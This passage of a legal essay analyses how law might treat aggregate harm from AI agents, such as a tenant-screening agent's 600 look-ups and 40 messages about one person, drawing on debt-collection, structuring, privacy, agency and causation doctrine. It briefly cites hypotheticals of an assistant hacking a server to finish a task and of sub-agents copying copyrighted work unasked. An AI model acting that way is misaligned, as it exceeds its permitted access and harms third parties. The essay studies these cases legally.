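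The number of calls is thus evidence of intent. This makes Regulation F more useful than stalking law in cases involving AI agents, because a victim can start with a call log and leave the company to explain it. The company might reply that its software placed the calls and nobody intended to annoy anyone, but whether that reply should succeed depends on whose intent counts.

ACA International notes that the rule counts calls to a particular person about a particular debt. Someone with three debts at the same agency could therefore receive 21 calls in a week without the agency exceeding seven for any of them. This is a weakness in the unit of assessment, and the same problem arises with the screening company's three landlords.

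### Cash deposits kept below $10,000

Banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government, as the law firm Federal Criminal Defense Advocates explains in *31 U.S. Code § 5324*. Federal regulations also require a bank to add up the cash deposits it knows were made by or for the same person on one business day. If a customer deposits $6,000 in the morning and $5,000 in the afternoon, the bank must therefore report them. This duty doesn't depend on the customer's reasons, and it is legal to deposit more than $10,000.

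A customer with $19,000 can keep each day's total below the reporting threshold by paying in $9,500 on Monday and $9,500 on Tuesday. The second rule, a statute titled *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* (govinfo), makes it an offence to arrange transactions "for the purpose of evading" a report. Combs (2026) notes in *§ 5324* that this can be a crime even if the money came from a lawful source. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, according to FindLaw. It rises to ten if the offender was breaking another federal law or if the splitting was part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in 12 months.

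A shopkeeper who takes in $9,500 in cash every day can deposit it daily without committing an offence. Over two days, the shopkeeper's bank records might look identical to those of the customer who divided $19,000, and only the purpose differs. The offence also shows that acts can be criminal together even when each is innocent on its own. Judge Sentelle's objection that zeros add up to zero does not apply, because the wrong lies in the plan to avoid the report.

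### Watching someone in public

The closest private-law counterpart to the mosaic theory comes from a dispute between Ralph Nader and General Motors. Nader was about to publish *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which criticised the safety of American cars. He alleged in his complaint that the company responded with a campaign to intimidate him, in which its agents questioned his acquaintances about his politics, religion and sex life, followed him in public, tapped his telephone, made threatening calls to his home and arranged for women to proposition him.

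In 1970, New York's highest court considered whether these allegations could support a claim for invasion of privacy. It had to apply the law of the District of Columbia, where most of the events had taken place, and so had to predict what the courts there would decide. All seven judges let the claim proceed, but they split four to three on the reasoning.

Fuld (1970), in *Nader v. General Motors Corp*, wrote for the majority that "the mere gathering of information about a particular individual" does not invade privacy unless the information is confidential and the defendant obtained it by unreasonably intrusive means. The wiretapping clearly met this test, but the interviews did not, because Nader's acquaintances already knew whatever they told the agents. Following him in public might qualify if it was "overzealous", and one agent had allegedly come close enough in a bank to see the denominations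 of the notes Nader was withdrawing. The threatening calls did not invade his privacy, because their purpose was not to gather information. They belonged to a separate tort, intentional infliction of emotional distress, which requires severe distress and a deliberate, malicious campaign.

In *Nader v. General Motors Corp*, Breitel thought it was too early to sort the allegations one by one. He accepted that what a person does in public may not be confidential, "especially if taken singly or in small numbers", but thought that "extensive or exhaustive monitoring and cataloguing of acts normally disconnected and anonymous" might still invade privacy. He added that allegations that fail separately may succeed in combination. Justice Alito used a nearly identical phrase, "monitor and catalog", in *Jones* 42 years later.

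Breitel's opinion was about a private company, so it could help the tenant where the Fourth Amendment cannot. But it is weak authority because it had the support of three of the seven judges, who were predicting another jurisdiction's law before any trial, and Breitel said only that the point was "at least arguably" right.

He also saw why the distress tort would rarely help someone in Nader's position. Nader would have to show that General Motors wanted to distress him rather than find something disgraceful about him. A company that compiles a file on someone usually wants to use the file and doesn't care how that person feels about it.

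### Innocent acts usually need a bad purpose

| Rule | Unit of assessment | Time window | Threshold | Mental element |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile work environment | Linked acts that make up one environment | No fixed limit, if one act falls within the filing period of 180 or 300 days | All the circumstances | Discrimination, but no plan to create the total |
| Federal stalking | Acts that share one purpose | None | Two acts, plus fear or substantial distress | Intent to kill, injure, harass or intimidate |
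| Regulation F | Calls to one person about one debt | Seven consecutive days | More than seven calls, or one too soon after a conversation | Intent to annoy, abuse or harass, presumed above the threshold |
| Cash reporting | Cash paid in by or for one person at one bank | One business day | More than $10,000 | None for the customer |
| Deposit splitting | Transactions arranged to avoid a report | None | One such arrangement | Purpose of evading the report |
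| Invasion of privacy, on Breitel's view | The whole campaign of watching | None | Exhaustive monitoring and cataloguing | No wish to cause distress |
| Infliction of emotional distress | The whole campaign of harassment | None | Severe distress | Deliberate and malicious |

The rules differ most in the intent they require, apparently because the individual acts differ in how bad they are. A racial insult is already objectionable, even if it is too minor to sue over, so a court can add insults together without asking whether anyone intended the total. This resembles the weak form of the mosaic theory, in which each part matters a little on its own. A bank deposit or a drive past someone's office is not objectionable in itself. When the law punishes a series of such acts, it generally relies on the defendant's bad purpose to make them wrongful.

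Cash reporting covers innocent acts but has no such requirement, because the consequences are mild and nobody goes to prison for depositing $11,000. Breitel's version of the privacy tort is the exception, since it would make a company pay damages for a set of innocent observations made without malice. That may be why a majority of the court would not go that far.

### Two antitrust decisions that seem to conflict

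Antitrust law, which protects competition between businesses, contains strong statements both for and against judging conduct as a whole. In *Continental Ore Co. v. Union Carbide & Carbon Corp.* (1962), a company that had failed in the vanadium business accused its larger rivals of conspiring to monopolise the trade. A jury found for the rivals. The appeals court thought there was too little evidence for a jury to find that the rivals' illegal acts had caused the failure. The Supreme Court ordered a new trial, partly because the trial judge had excluded evidence about the industry before the company entered it. That evidence could help show that a conspiracy was already under way when the company arrived.

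The Supreme Court also warned judges against "tightly compartmentalizing the various factual components and wiping the slate clean" after examining each one. Lower courts, including a federal court in Rhode Island in 2018, have continued to quote the sentence.

The other decision, *Pacific Bell Telephone Co. v. linkLine Communications, Inc.* (2009), concerned internet access over telephone lines in California. AT&T controlled most of the lines into people's homes. It leased capacity to four independent internet providers while competing with them for customers. The providers claimed that AT&T had squeezed their profits by charging them a high wholesale price and its own customers a low retail price.

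Suppose AT&T charged a provider $30 a month for a line and charged its own customers $32 a month for the finished service. A provider with other costs of $5 a month per customer would lose $3 a month on each one if it matched AT&T's price. A price squeeze is a combined harm in the strict sense because the loss comes from the gap between the two prices and cannot be seen from either price alone.

Five justices held that the providers had no claim. AT&T had to sell them access only because a regulator had made this a condition of a merger. Antitrust law did not require AT&T to deal with its rivals, so it could not require a wholesale price that suited them. The retail price was lawful too, because the complaint before the Court did not allege that AT&T was selling below cost and would probably recover its losses later. Mondaq's *The Supreme Court Puts the Squeeze on Price Squeeze Claims* describes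 the providers as making "two allegations in one". Chief Justice Roberts wrote that two wrong claims "do not make one that is right". The other four justices agreed with the result but did not join his opinion.

Roberts's phrase is less convincing than his practical reasons, because showing that each price is lawful does not prove that the pair is harmless. He argued that courts would have to police two prices at once, either of which could change at any time. He also argued that the usual test, which requires a firm to leave its rivals a "fair" or "adequate" margin, would turn judges into price regulators. A firm trying to comply would have no safe harbour, meaning no price it could be sure was legal. Kerr made much the same objection to the mosaic theory.

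The two decisions can be reconciled. The vanadium company accused its rivals of conspiracy and monopolisation, wrongs named in the statute. Each episode was evidence of one of those wrongs, and a court that considers evidence piece by piece will often miss what it proves as a whole. The internet providers, by contrast, wanted the Court to recognise a new wrong. *Continental Ore* is therefore a sound guide once the law has defined the whole course of conduct as wrongful, but it does not help a plaintiff persuade a court to define it that way.

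Whether a court should recognise a new wrong depends partly on why the law permits the individual acts. The law permits price cuts because customers benefit, and they still benefit when the same firm charges its rivals high prices. Penalising the combination could discourage firms from cutting prices. By contrast, the law usually ignores a single unpleasant remark at work because it is too small to justify a lawsuit, and that reason becomes weaker with each further remark. The reasoning in *linkLine* is right for acts worth encouraging, but it is a poor reason to ignore acts that the law tolerates only because they are trivial.

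The look-ups about the tenant fall between the two. People should be free to read public sources, including about their neighbours, and a rule that made them nervous about it would be harmful. But checking whether a tenant pays her rent doesn't take 600 look-ups. The screening company could reasonably demand to know in advance how much research is safe, which is the kind of guidance the Court thought AT&T lacked.

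### When to use a number and when to use a standard

A fixed number gives a company that certainty. A debt collector can program its system to stop after the seventh call, without anyone having to judge how annoyed the recipient is. Courts can apply the number consistently, since two judges with the same call log will reach the same count.

The drawback of a numerical limit is that people can use up the whole allowance. A collector can make seven unanswered calls to someone every week, or 364 in a year, without exceeding Regulation F's limit. An AI agent makes this worse. A human collector with a long list will often forget a call or lose interest, whereas an agent told to make as many calls as the rule allows can call everyone on the list exactly seven times every week. The limit may also have been chosen on the assumption that few people would reach it.

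An open standard is harder to exploit in this way. An employer cannot protect itself by limiting managers to four racist jokes a month, because a court will consider the nature and effect of the jokes. A standard can also account for harm that a count would miss, such as one threat that is worse than fifty jokes. But nobody can say beforehand which joke will make the environment hostile, and two courts may disagree about the same facts.

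This uncertainty does little harm in workplace law, because a cautious employer can ban racist jokes altogether and lose nothing of value. But a business in AT&T's position could protect itself only by charging its customers more. Standards therefore work best for conduct that nobody needs, while numerical limits work best for conduct that is useful in moderation, such as collection calls, cash deposits and background checks. A vague limit on look-ups would probably lead cautious companies to do too little research while careless ones carried on as before.

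A rule against deliberate splitting fixes part of the problem with numerical limits. It covers the customer who divides $19,000 over two days, and a similar rule could cover a company that opened three accounts to stay under a limit on look-ups. But it applies only when someone has divided a whole, so it doesn't cover a collector that simply makes the seven calls a week that the limit on calls allows. The prosecutor must also prove that the purpose of the splitting was to evade the legal limit, which may be impossible if an agent spread out its work for a harmless reason, such as a website's limit on daily visits.

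The bank's daily total does not have this problem, because it includes every deposit the bank knows was made for one person, whatever the reason for dividing them. A broad unit of assessment can cover much of the conduct that an anti-splitting rule targets, without anyone having to prove intent. The splitting offence is still needed for people who avoid the daily total by spreading deposits over different days, as the customer did by waiting until Tuesday.

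A presumption is a further compromise. Under Regulation F, most collectors can follow the number, while a court can still act against a collector that stays below it but behaves abusively. This leaves some uncertainty on both sides of the number, which seems justified for conduct that software carries out on a large scale, since a rigid limit would be too easy to exploit.

### What the tenant could claim

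In the tenant's case, a stalking charge would meet the requirement for repeated acts but fail for lack of human intent. The law requires only two acts, and the agent performed 640 concerning her as part of one task. A prosecutor could also put the look-ups and the messages in the same unit without having to measure one against the other. But nobody at the screening company intended to harass or intimidate her. The landlords wanted to know about a prospective tenant, and the company wanted their business. The charge could succeed only if the evidence showed such intent, for example that a landlord had asked for the messages in order to frighten her away.

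A claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress would fail for the same reason. The messages were polite and were not part of a malicious campaign. Her claim would be stronger if, after the tenth message, she had asked the company to stop, and an employee had read her request but let the agent continue. The remaining 30 messages would be some evidence that a person knew what the agent was doing to her and accepted it, though a court might still find that this fell short of malice.

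Regulation F does not apply, because she owes no debt and the agent did not telephone her, but a similar rule for messages would help her a great deal. Thirty days is four weeks and two days, so an agent limited to seven messages in any seven consecutive days could send at most 35. One that sent 40 must have exceeded the limit at least once. The law would then presume harassment, and the company would have to rebut that presumption. If the rule counted each landlord's messages separately, however, the agent could have sent 13 or 14 for each without exceeding the limit.

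The rules on hostile environments would not help her either, even if a legislature extended them to companies that screen tenants. Nothing suggests that the agent treated her as it did because of her religion or illness, which it discovered only along the way. A discrimination claim would have to compare her with other applicants, which would make it a case of pattern harm.

A ban on splitting would do little about the 600 look-ups. The company divided the work because it had three clients, not to avoid a limit. A monthly cap that counted look-ups regardless of who ordered them could apply to the company whatever its motives, but the rules described here include no such cap.

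The remaining option is the privacy tort. Her claim over the look-ups fails under Fuld's test, because everything the agent read was publicly available through what Fuld called "normal inquiry or observation". It could survive under Breitel's test, because the agent exhaustively catalogued facts that were normally disconnected. This is the only claim here that avoids the problem of intent, since she would not have to prove that anyone wished her harm. The company would answer that landlords have a good economic reason to check applicants, and Breitel was concerned with intrusions that lack such a justification. That answer is persuasive for her rental history and income, but much less so for her place of worship, her illness and the hours when her home is empty.

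## Tying an agent's many acts to a responsible person or company

Breitel's test would let a court judge all 600 look-ups together, but the tenant would still need somebody to sue. The agent is software, which has no money and cannot be a defendant. The obvious defendant is the screening company, but none of its employees did the look-ups, so her lawyer has to show that the agent's acts count as the company's, which is called attribution. Attributing a single act is often simple, but when the harm comes only from the total, the lawyer must attribute enough acts to the same company to make up that total. Some claims also require proof that the company knew or intended what the acts amounted to.

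### What counts as one agent

Agents usually work in sessions, so describing "the agent" as one thing that worked for 30 days is a simplification. The underlying model can draw on what it has read during a session, but it keeps nothing afterward unless the surrounding software has saved notes. If the screening company ran a separate copy for each landlord and started a fresh session every morning, there would be 90 sessions in 30 days, with six or seven look-ups in each. The developer might also replace the model with a newer version halfway through the month.

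Agents can create other agents too. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes a hypothetical user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. To gather material, the agent launches several smaller agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted work. The user never asked for any copying, and the agents that did it cannot be sued.

If a court treated every session as a separate agent, the company could keep each agent's total low by restarting the software more often. Treating everything a model does as the work of one agent would be equally wrong, since thousands of unrelated businesses may use that model. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) offers a more useful definition of an agent, which includes copies, agents created by another agent, and groups of agents acting together.

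For most purposes a court only has to know for whom the work was done, not where one agent stops and another begins. If two clerks at the screening company had shared the tenant's file, a judge would not need to know which clerk had read which page, and the same is true of 90 sessions following the company's instructions. Which session did what matters more if the tenant claims that one version of the model was defective, or if her claim depends on what the company knew.

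### Treating the company as the agent's employer

Agency law governs relationships in which one person, the agent, acts for another, the principal. AI agents share the name, but a legal agent must consent to the role, which software cannot do. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), reports the views of more than 20 lawyers from government, universities and business. They agreed that AI agents are not legal persons, discussed agency law briefly, and concentrated on contract and negligence. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, relies much more on agency law, but as a source of principles rather than as law that already applies to software.

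Under the main rule, a principal is liable for an agent's tort if the agent had authority to do the act or the principal later approved it. The tenant can easily show authority, because the company told the agent to research her and the agent did so. IMDA's group thought that when an agent follows its instructions, courts can "look through" it to whoever gave them. The group saw the difficult cases as those in which an agent disobeys. The tenant's case is easier in this respect than most that worry writers on AI liability.

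The agent committed no tort for the company to answer for, since 600 innocent look-ups are still innocent when the company is treated as having made them. Attributing the look-ups to the company helps her only if there is a rule that applies to the total, such as Breitel's test or a statutory cap. A court can then apply that rule to all the look-ups as the company's own course of conduct.

She might also consider suing the landlords. Kolt notes that agency law allows an agent to have several principals, but its rules for such cases mostly concern fairness among the principals. A trustee, for instance, may have to treat beneficiaries impartially. These rules give little help to an outsider harmed by the combined effect of several principals' instructions.

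The landlords would add that they had only hired a contractor. Someone who sets a goal but leaves the methods to an independent contractor is generally not liable for the contractor's torts. *Acting with AI* applies the same rule to people who give an agent a broad task, and would instead place responsibility on the developer or deployer that gave the agent wide powers. Courts may take a broader view of who acts for whom, since in *Mobley v. Workday* (2024) a federal judge let a claim proceed that an AI screening vendor had acted as an employer's agent.

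Control over the agent is a poor test of whether the screening company itself is liable. Kolt quotes a warning that, under that test, operators could avoid liability by failing to control their programs. A company that never checked its agent's work would be safer from lawsuits than one that reviewed every session.

*Acting with AI* also borrows the distinction between a detour, in which an employee strays briefly from the job, and a frolic, in which the employee abandons it. An employer is not liable for a frolic. Under the paper's proposal, if an agent replaces its assigned goal with another, the user would not be liable, and the developer would be strictly liable for a defective design.

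It would have courts tell the situations apart by classifying "the specific harmful step", using the log to answer four questions. Did a human set a goal? Does a chain of subgoals or actions connect that goal to the step? Did the agent have permission for the step? Did it cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation? The answers favour the company for each look-up about the tenant. A court could ask the same questions about the delivery of the profile, which affects a third party and might have needed confirmation, but that would leave out the messages.

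A less prominent part of the proposal would help her more. It would require developers to build in periodic checks that an agent is still doing what its user wanted. One suggested check is a budget for the number of actions, which limits the total even when every action is permissible.

### Negligence as one failure lasting a month

A negligence claim does not require a wrongful look-up, because the company's own carelessness can be the wrong. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American case law, makes a principal liable for harm caused by negligence in "selecting, training, retaining, supervising, or otherwise controlling" an agent. Kolt suggests a comparable rule for those who design, deploy and supervise AI agents. The tenant's lawyer would then argue that the company committed one negligent omission by letting an agent research a named person for a month without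 limiting the total number of look-ups.

Existing law offers some support for the argument, even without a new rule for AI. The California Senate Judiciary Committee describes state law as making people responsible for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care in managing their property, and an agent running on a company's account seems close enough to property for that rule to apply.

The screening company might deny that it owed the tenant any duty. IMDA's group considered a hypothetical in which a woman tells her assistant to sign her up for a class. The server holding her details is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks into it and exposes other people's files. Some of those people later suffer identity theft. The group doubted whether the company that supplied the assistant had a close enough relationship with them to owe them a duty, since a broad rule might create a duty to the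 whole world. The tenant has a better argument than they do, because the screening company had her name and directed the agent at her.

She must then show what a careful company would have done. IMDA's group started from what each business controls. A deployer chooses how it uses an agent and can add safeguards suited to that use, but the group found it hard to say how many safeguards are reasonable.

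The popular safeguard of having an employee approve each look-up in advance would have failed here, because the employee would have seen 600 harmless requests and approved them all. The company needed a person or software to monitor the total. A court could reasonably expect this of a business that sells research on individuals, but without a rule on how much research is too much, the company would dispute where it should have stopped.

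The company could also argue that it did not foresee what the agent would find. IMDA explains that negligence law generally requires a defendant to have been able to foresee the type of harm, but not the exact way it came about. A screening company need not have predicted which pages would reveal the tenant's illness if it could have predicted that exhaustive research would expose private facts about people. Kolt doubts whether a foreseeability requirement suits agents that behave so unpredictably. The requirement may cause less trouble in cases like the tenant's, where the agent does what its deployer wanted but does it far too thoroughly.

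Damages may be a greater obstacle than any of this. American courts are cautious about compensating distress alone in negligence cases, and she has no physical injury.

### When the agent itself is defective

Product liability would let her sue the developer if she could show a defect. A manufacturing defect makes one item worse than its maker intended, as when a bottle leaves the factory with a crack. A design defect affects every item made to the same plan.

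Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that AI resembles traditional products in most relevant ways, so tort law needs adjustment rather than replacement. One proposed adjustment is to treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. A developer could then be liable for an agent that learned from poor examples, even if nobody chose them carelessly.

The tenant would argue that the training data contained too few examples of an agent stopping its research on a person before it went too far. People could make a similar argument after almost any harmful behaviour. IMDA's paper points out that nobody can say in general how many examples it takes to train a model properly. The agent also worked as the developer intended, which makes it harder to claim that something went wrong in its making.

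A design claim fits better, because a design is a single choice that affects every later act. Her lawyer could argue that an agent sold for researching people should let its deployer set a per-person limit that applies across all sessions. The claim against the developer would be weak if the developer had offered such a limit and the company had switched it off, or if the developer had sold a general-purpose agent without knowing that anyone would use it to screen tenants.

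Agency law expects more care from agents with special skills. Kolt warns that applying this rule to AI could unintentionally discourage well-resourced developers from building specialised agents. They might leave work such as tenant screening to smaller companies with less money for safety.

Whether these claims are available also depends on the country. Singapore's product liability rules do not cover losses from AI, while the European Union's revised directive applies to defective AI systems that reach the market after December 9, 2026.

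### Adding up what a company's employees know

Some claims require proof of what the company knew, and in a large organisation each employee may know only a little. The leading American case on this problem is the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), which concerned the $10,000 cash-reporting rule.

On 31 occasions between May 1983 and July 1984, a customer named James McDonough visited the same bank branch and handed a teller two to four cheques together. Each cheque was for less than $10,000, but he left every time with more than $10,000 in cash. The bank didn't report these withdrawals until May 1985, after it received a grand jury subpoena. It argued that the cheques were separate transactions, but the court disagreed because the teller had handed over the money all at once.

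To convict the bank of a felony, prosecutors also had to prove that it broke the rule willfully, which required knowledge of the duty to report. The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what all its employees knew within the scope of their work. If one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest, the bank knew all of it.

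The bank objected that the instruction would let a jury convict it merely for poor internal communications. The First Circuit called the instruction "not only proper but necessary" because companies routinely divide knowledge among their employees. Without it, a company could plead ignorance because no one person had put the facts together.

The court did not let the jury construct a guilty intention in the same way. Prosecutors had to show either that an employee had willfully failed to file a report or that the bank as an organisation had been flagrantly indifferent to its duties. The jury could consider how well the bank had informed its staff, checked their compliance and responded to warnings. A former teller testified that a head teller had once decided not to report McDonough because he was "a good customer". Other employees had suspected that he was a bookmaker.

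This evidence makes the case a weaker precedent for combining employees' knowledge than the famous instruction suggests. The head tellers knew both what McDonough was doing and what the law required, so the jury may not have needed to combine anything. *The Mythology of Aggregate Corporate Knowledge* (Hagemann and Grinstein, 1997) similarly argues that courts and commentators had read far too much into the decision. Still, the jury acquitted McDonough and the two head tellers of the charges it considered against them and convicted only the bank.

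Later courts have been reluctant to extend the doctrine to fraud. In *Southland Securities v. INSpire* (2004), the Fifth Circuit looked to the state of mind of the officials responsible for a misleading statement rather than to everything known across the company. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), the D.C. Circuit set aside a verdict under the False Claims Act, which penalises false claims for government money, because the trial judge had let the jury find the required knowledge by combining what different employees knew, even if each was innocent.

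The objection resembles Judge Sentelle's complaint about the mosaic theory, because both concern a court combining blameless parts into a blameworthy whole. The objection is strongest when the law punishes dishonesty, because a person cannot lie about a fact they don't know. It is weaker when a company has a duty to find out the facts, as when a bank must report large withdrawals.

### Sessions that do not share memory

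An agent's separate sessions share no information unless one leaves a record for the next. Suppose the tenant answered the tenth message by asking the company to stop, and only the agent read her reply. The session ended that evening without leaving a note of her request, so a new session sent the eleventh message the next morning. No employee knew she had objected, and no single session had a record of both her objection and the message that followed.

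Under the reasoning in *Bank of New England*, the company would know both facts if a court accepted that what an agent reads counts as the company's knowledge, even though the doctrine developed for employees. The company could argue that it doesn't "know" every unread letter that arrives at its office. But it had put the agent in charge of its correspondence, so her reply reached the only recipient the company had provided.

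The case for adding up knowledge is stronger for software in one way. Employees need time to tell each other everything, and some failures are inevitable in a large bank, but a company can give all its sessions access to the same list of people who have asked for no more messages. If it chooses not to, a jury might see this as the organisational indifference that the First Circuit described. That would help establish liability under a statute that penalises indifference, but probably not in a claim for emotional distress that requires malice.

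There should still be a limit. If three sessions had separately learned about the tenant's illness, religion and daily routine, and nobody had combined the results, it would be strange to hold that the company knew all three together. The law also should not push companies to merge all their files on a person to monitor how much they know. The company could have counted look-ups without combining what they revealed. Here the limit does not protect the company, because the agent put everything into one profile.

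### Finding an intention behind the total

Intent is harder to attribute than knowledge. IMDA's paper discusses *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), a Singapore case in which two companies' computers traded cryptocurrency with each other. After a technical failure, one company's program sold Ethereum for Bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. The other side wanted to cancel the trades but could do so only if the seller had known of the mistake. The majority considered what the programmer had known when writing the program, found no knowledge of a mistake, and upheld the trades. The dissenting judge would have asked whether any reasonable trader who saw the result would have recognised it as a mistake.

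The majority's test is difficult to apply to AI agents, which may make choices that no programmer considered. It is especially unhelpful for aggregate harm, because someone who writes instructions on the first day may have no idea what they will add up to by the thirtieth. The dissenting judge's test starts from the result, where the total is visible, but as IMDA's paper notes, nobody can be sure beforehand what a court will consider reasonable.

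Mukherjee and Chang propose looking for evidence in the agent's design and behaviour, using its pursuit of goals as a proxy for intent, its predictions for foresight, and its safety features for care. A court would then draw a graph connecting the agent to the people and companies that built, adapted, deployed and used it, to trace responsibility back to human choices. They do not treat the agent as a person or blame it.

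Such a graph could include all 90 sessions and any smaller agents they created, which makes it better suited to a long series of acts than a search for one harmful step. But the proxy for intent would show only that the agent was trying to learn about the tenant, not that anyone wanted to hurt her. It would be unfair to infer malice from the agent's persistence, because its maker built it to be persistent. The other two proxies could support a negligence claim, for example if the agent had predicted that its research would expose her illness and had no safeguard against continuing.

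### Making deployers pay without proof of fault

Strict liability for deployers would avoid most of these questions. A company that used an agent would pay for the harm the agent caused, even if no one had been careless. IMDA's group was divided. Supporters said it would spare victims expensive disputes over which business was at fault, and would encourage companies to give agents narrower tasks. Opponents feared open-ended liability, and objected that companies that invest in safety would be treated no better than those that don't. One reply was that even a careful company had chosen to use a technology it knew to be unpredictable.

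Blycha and colleagues regard strict liability for deployers as an open legal question and warn that it could deter companies from using agents at all unless they have a way to manage and insure the risk. A narrower version might cover only high-risk uses or cap what a deployer could owe.

None of these adjustments settles which aggregate harms the law should compensate. If a deployer were strictly liable for every harm its agent caused, the tenant could recover damages without proving fault or identifying a wrongful look-up. But so could an applicant who lost a flat because an agent had truthfully reported years of unpaid rent. A legislature would still need to specify which harms count, and for the tenant this means deciding how much a stranger may find out about her.

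Kolt suggests deciding who should pay by asking who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it. These considerations may favour different defendants. A small screening company could have limited the look-ups but may be unable to pay damages, while a developer that can afford them may know nothing about the tenant.

### What the law provides at the end of 2026

Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing in their defence that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm", according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. They may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others.

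The statute prevents a company from blaming its agent as an independent wrongdoer, but it does not create a new claim or make innocent acts wrongful. A defendant may also try to make the same argument indirectly by saying that nobody could have foreseen what such an autonomous system would do. Courts will have to decide when evidence about foreseeability becomes the forbidden defence. The statute would do little to weaken the screening company's defence, since its best argument is that every look-up was lawful, whoever made it.

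Singapore has not legislated on this point. Most of IMDA's group thought existing contract and negligence law could deal with many cases, perhaps with some adaptation. They expected claimants to struggle with technical evidence and the number of businesses involved. They left open who should pay when everyone has taken care and an agent still does something unforeseeable. The paper makes no specific recommendations.

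Court decisions offer limited guidance. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but that dispute did not involve an agent carrying out a long task. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over alleged cyberattacks involving its agents. Blycha and colleagues report that the state also accuses the company of developing and testing powerful models without adequate safeguards or monitoring. That allegation, on which no court has yet ruled, resembles the tenant's best negligence argument because it concerns how a company supervised its agents over time.

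In a filing for its stock-market listing in November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it was unclear when an agent's actions would legally bind the user or company deploying it. Anthropic also said it might face claims over its agents' actions "even where the customer configured, deployed, or supervised the agent".

### Who could have seen all 600 look-ups

Each landlord could see 200 look-ups, or about seven a day, and had no reason to suspect that two others had ordered the same work. A landlord who misused the profile, for example by rejecting the tenant because of her religion, would be responsible for that decision, but the misuse would not make the landlord responsible for the other 400 look-ups. The developer supplied the agent but did not have the clients' files.

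Only the screening company could have seen how many look-ups it made about the tenant. If no employee saw the total, that would help the company defend against a claim based on intent. It would be a weak defense to negligence, because the tenant's complaint is that nobody was watching. Her strongest claim is therefore that the company should have counted the look-ups and set a limit, although she may be unable to recover damages for distress alone.

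The claim would be much weaker if the landlords had hired three different companies, each running its own copy of the same agent. Each company would have made 200 look-ups with no way of knowing about the other 400. The developer might then be the only business connected to all 600, but it could notice the total only by monitoring its customers' research. Those customers would have good reason to object, and the tenant might object too, because another company would be tracking her.

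## Proving that the acts together caused the harm

The tenant must also prove that the screening company's wrong caused her harm. Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the wrong, which is called the but-for test. If her lawyer applies this test to one look-up at a time, the company seems to have caused nothing, because the profile would be much the same without any single look-up. But the company plainly caused the harm if the lawyer applies the test to all 600 together, because there would be no profile without them.

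### Comparing the company with a careful one

The company cannot reasonably object to removing all 600 at once, since it made every one of them. If 600 strangers had each looked at one page, each could have blamed the other 599.

The hard part of her case is breach. The but-for test compares what happened with what would have happened if the company had behaved properly, not if it had done nothing. When a driver hits a pedestrian at 50 miles an hour on a street with a limit of 30, a court asks what would have happened at 30, not if the driver had stayed at home. If every look-up was proper, there is no improper conduct for the court to remove from the comparison.

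Her negligence claim suggests a way around this. If a careful company would have stopped after some number of look-ups, the look-ups beyond that number are the breach, even though none of them is worse than the earlier ones. The court can then ask whether she would have suffered the same harm if the company had stopped there.

Suppose that ten of the 600 pages, scattered at random through the month's work, hinted at her illness, and that any four were enough for the agent to infer it. Removing one hint would not have prevented the inference, since nine would remain. The table shows how likely the agent would have been to find at least four hints before reaching various limits.

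| Look-ups a careful company would allow | Excess look-ups | Chance of discovering the illness within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 540 | About 1% |
| 200 | 400 | About 44% |
| 300 | 300 | About 83% |

In a civil case she must show that her account is more likely than not to be true. With a limit of 60 or 200 she succeeds, because the agent would probably have missed the illness if it had stopped at the limit. With a limit of 300 she fails, even though the company made twice as many look-ups as it should have, because the agent would probably have discovered the illness before reaching the limit. A higher limit therefore makes it less likely both that the company breached it and that any breach caused the harm.

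The company's log could replace the assumption about random order. If four hints appear among the first 60 look-ups, even the strictest limit might not have protected her. But an agent limited to 60 look-ups might have chosen different pages, and would presumably have started with her rental history and income.

The same method gives an awkward result for the messages. A limit of seven in any seven days would have allowed up to 35 over the month, so at least five of the 40 were excessive. She would probably have been almost as upset after 35 polite messages as after 40, so the company could argue that the last five made no difference.

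### Lawful and unlawful dust

*Bonnington Castings v. Wardlaw* (1956), a British case, offers a more lenient test. Wardlaw, a steelworker, had breathed silica dust at work for eight years and developed a lung disease. Most of the dust came from pneumatic hammers, and his employer was not at fault for that because nobody knew a practical way to prevent it. The rest came from grinding machines whose extraction ducts the employer was legally required to keep clear but had not. Wardlaw could not prove that he would have stayed healthy breathing only the hammer dust.

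The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that he did not need to. It was enough that the unlawful dust had made a material contribution to the disease, which meant a contribution that was more than negligible. On that test the tenant has a good argument about the messages, since five out of 40 is an eighth of the total. (How much of her distress the company should then pay for is a question about damages.)

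Material contribution works well for additive harm, where each message or breath of dust adds to the same total. It works less well for the profile. If the agent found four hints within the lawful limit, the excess look-ups did not help it discover the illness, and a court that called them a contribution would make the company pay for harm those look-ups did not cause. For a combined harm, it seems better to ask what the agent would have worked out if it had stopped at the limit.

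### Several contributors, none of them necessary

Causation is harder to prove when the acts belong to different people. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, another influential summary of American case law, gives the example of three people who each carelessly lean on a car at a mountain overlook, sending it over the edge. None of them could have moved it alone, but any two could have, so the car would still have gone over if any one of them had not leaned on it. Under the but-for test, therefore, none of them caused the car's destruction.

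The legal scholar Richard Wright (1985) developed an answer in *Causation in Tort Law*, building on earlier work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. An act counts as a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the result. Any two of the three people were enough to move the car, but one alone was not, so each person was necessary to a sufficient pair and is a cause. The same reasoning would apply to three screening companies that pooled their findings about the tenant, if any two companies' findings would have revealed her illness.

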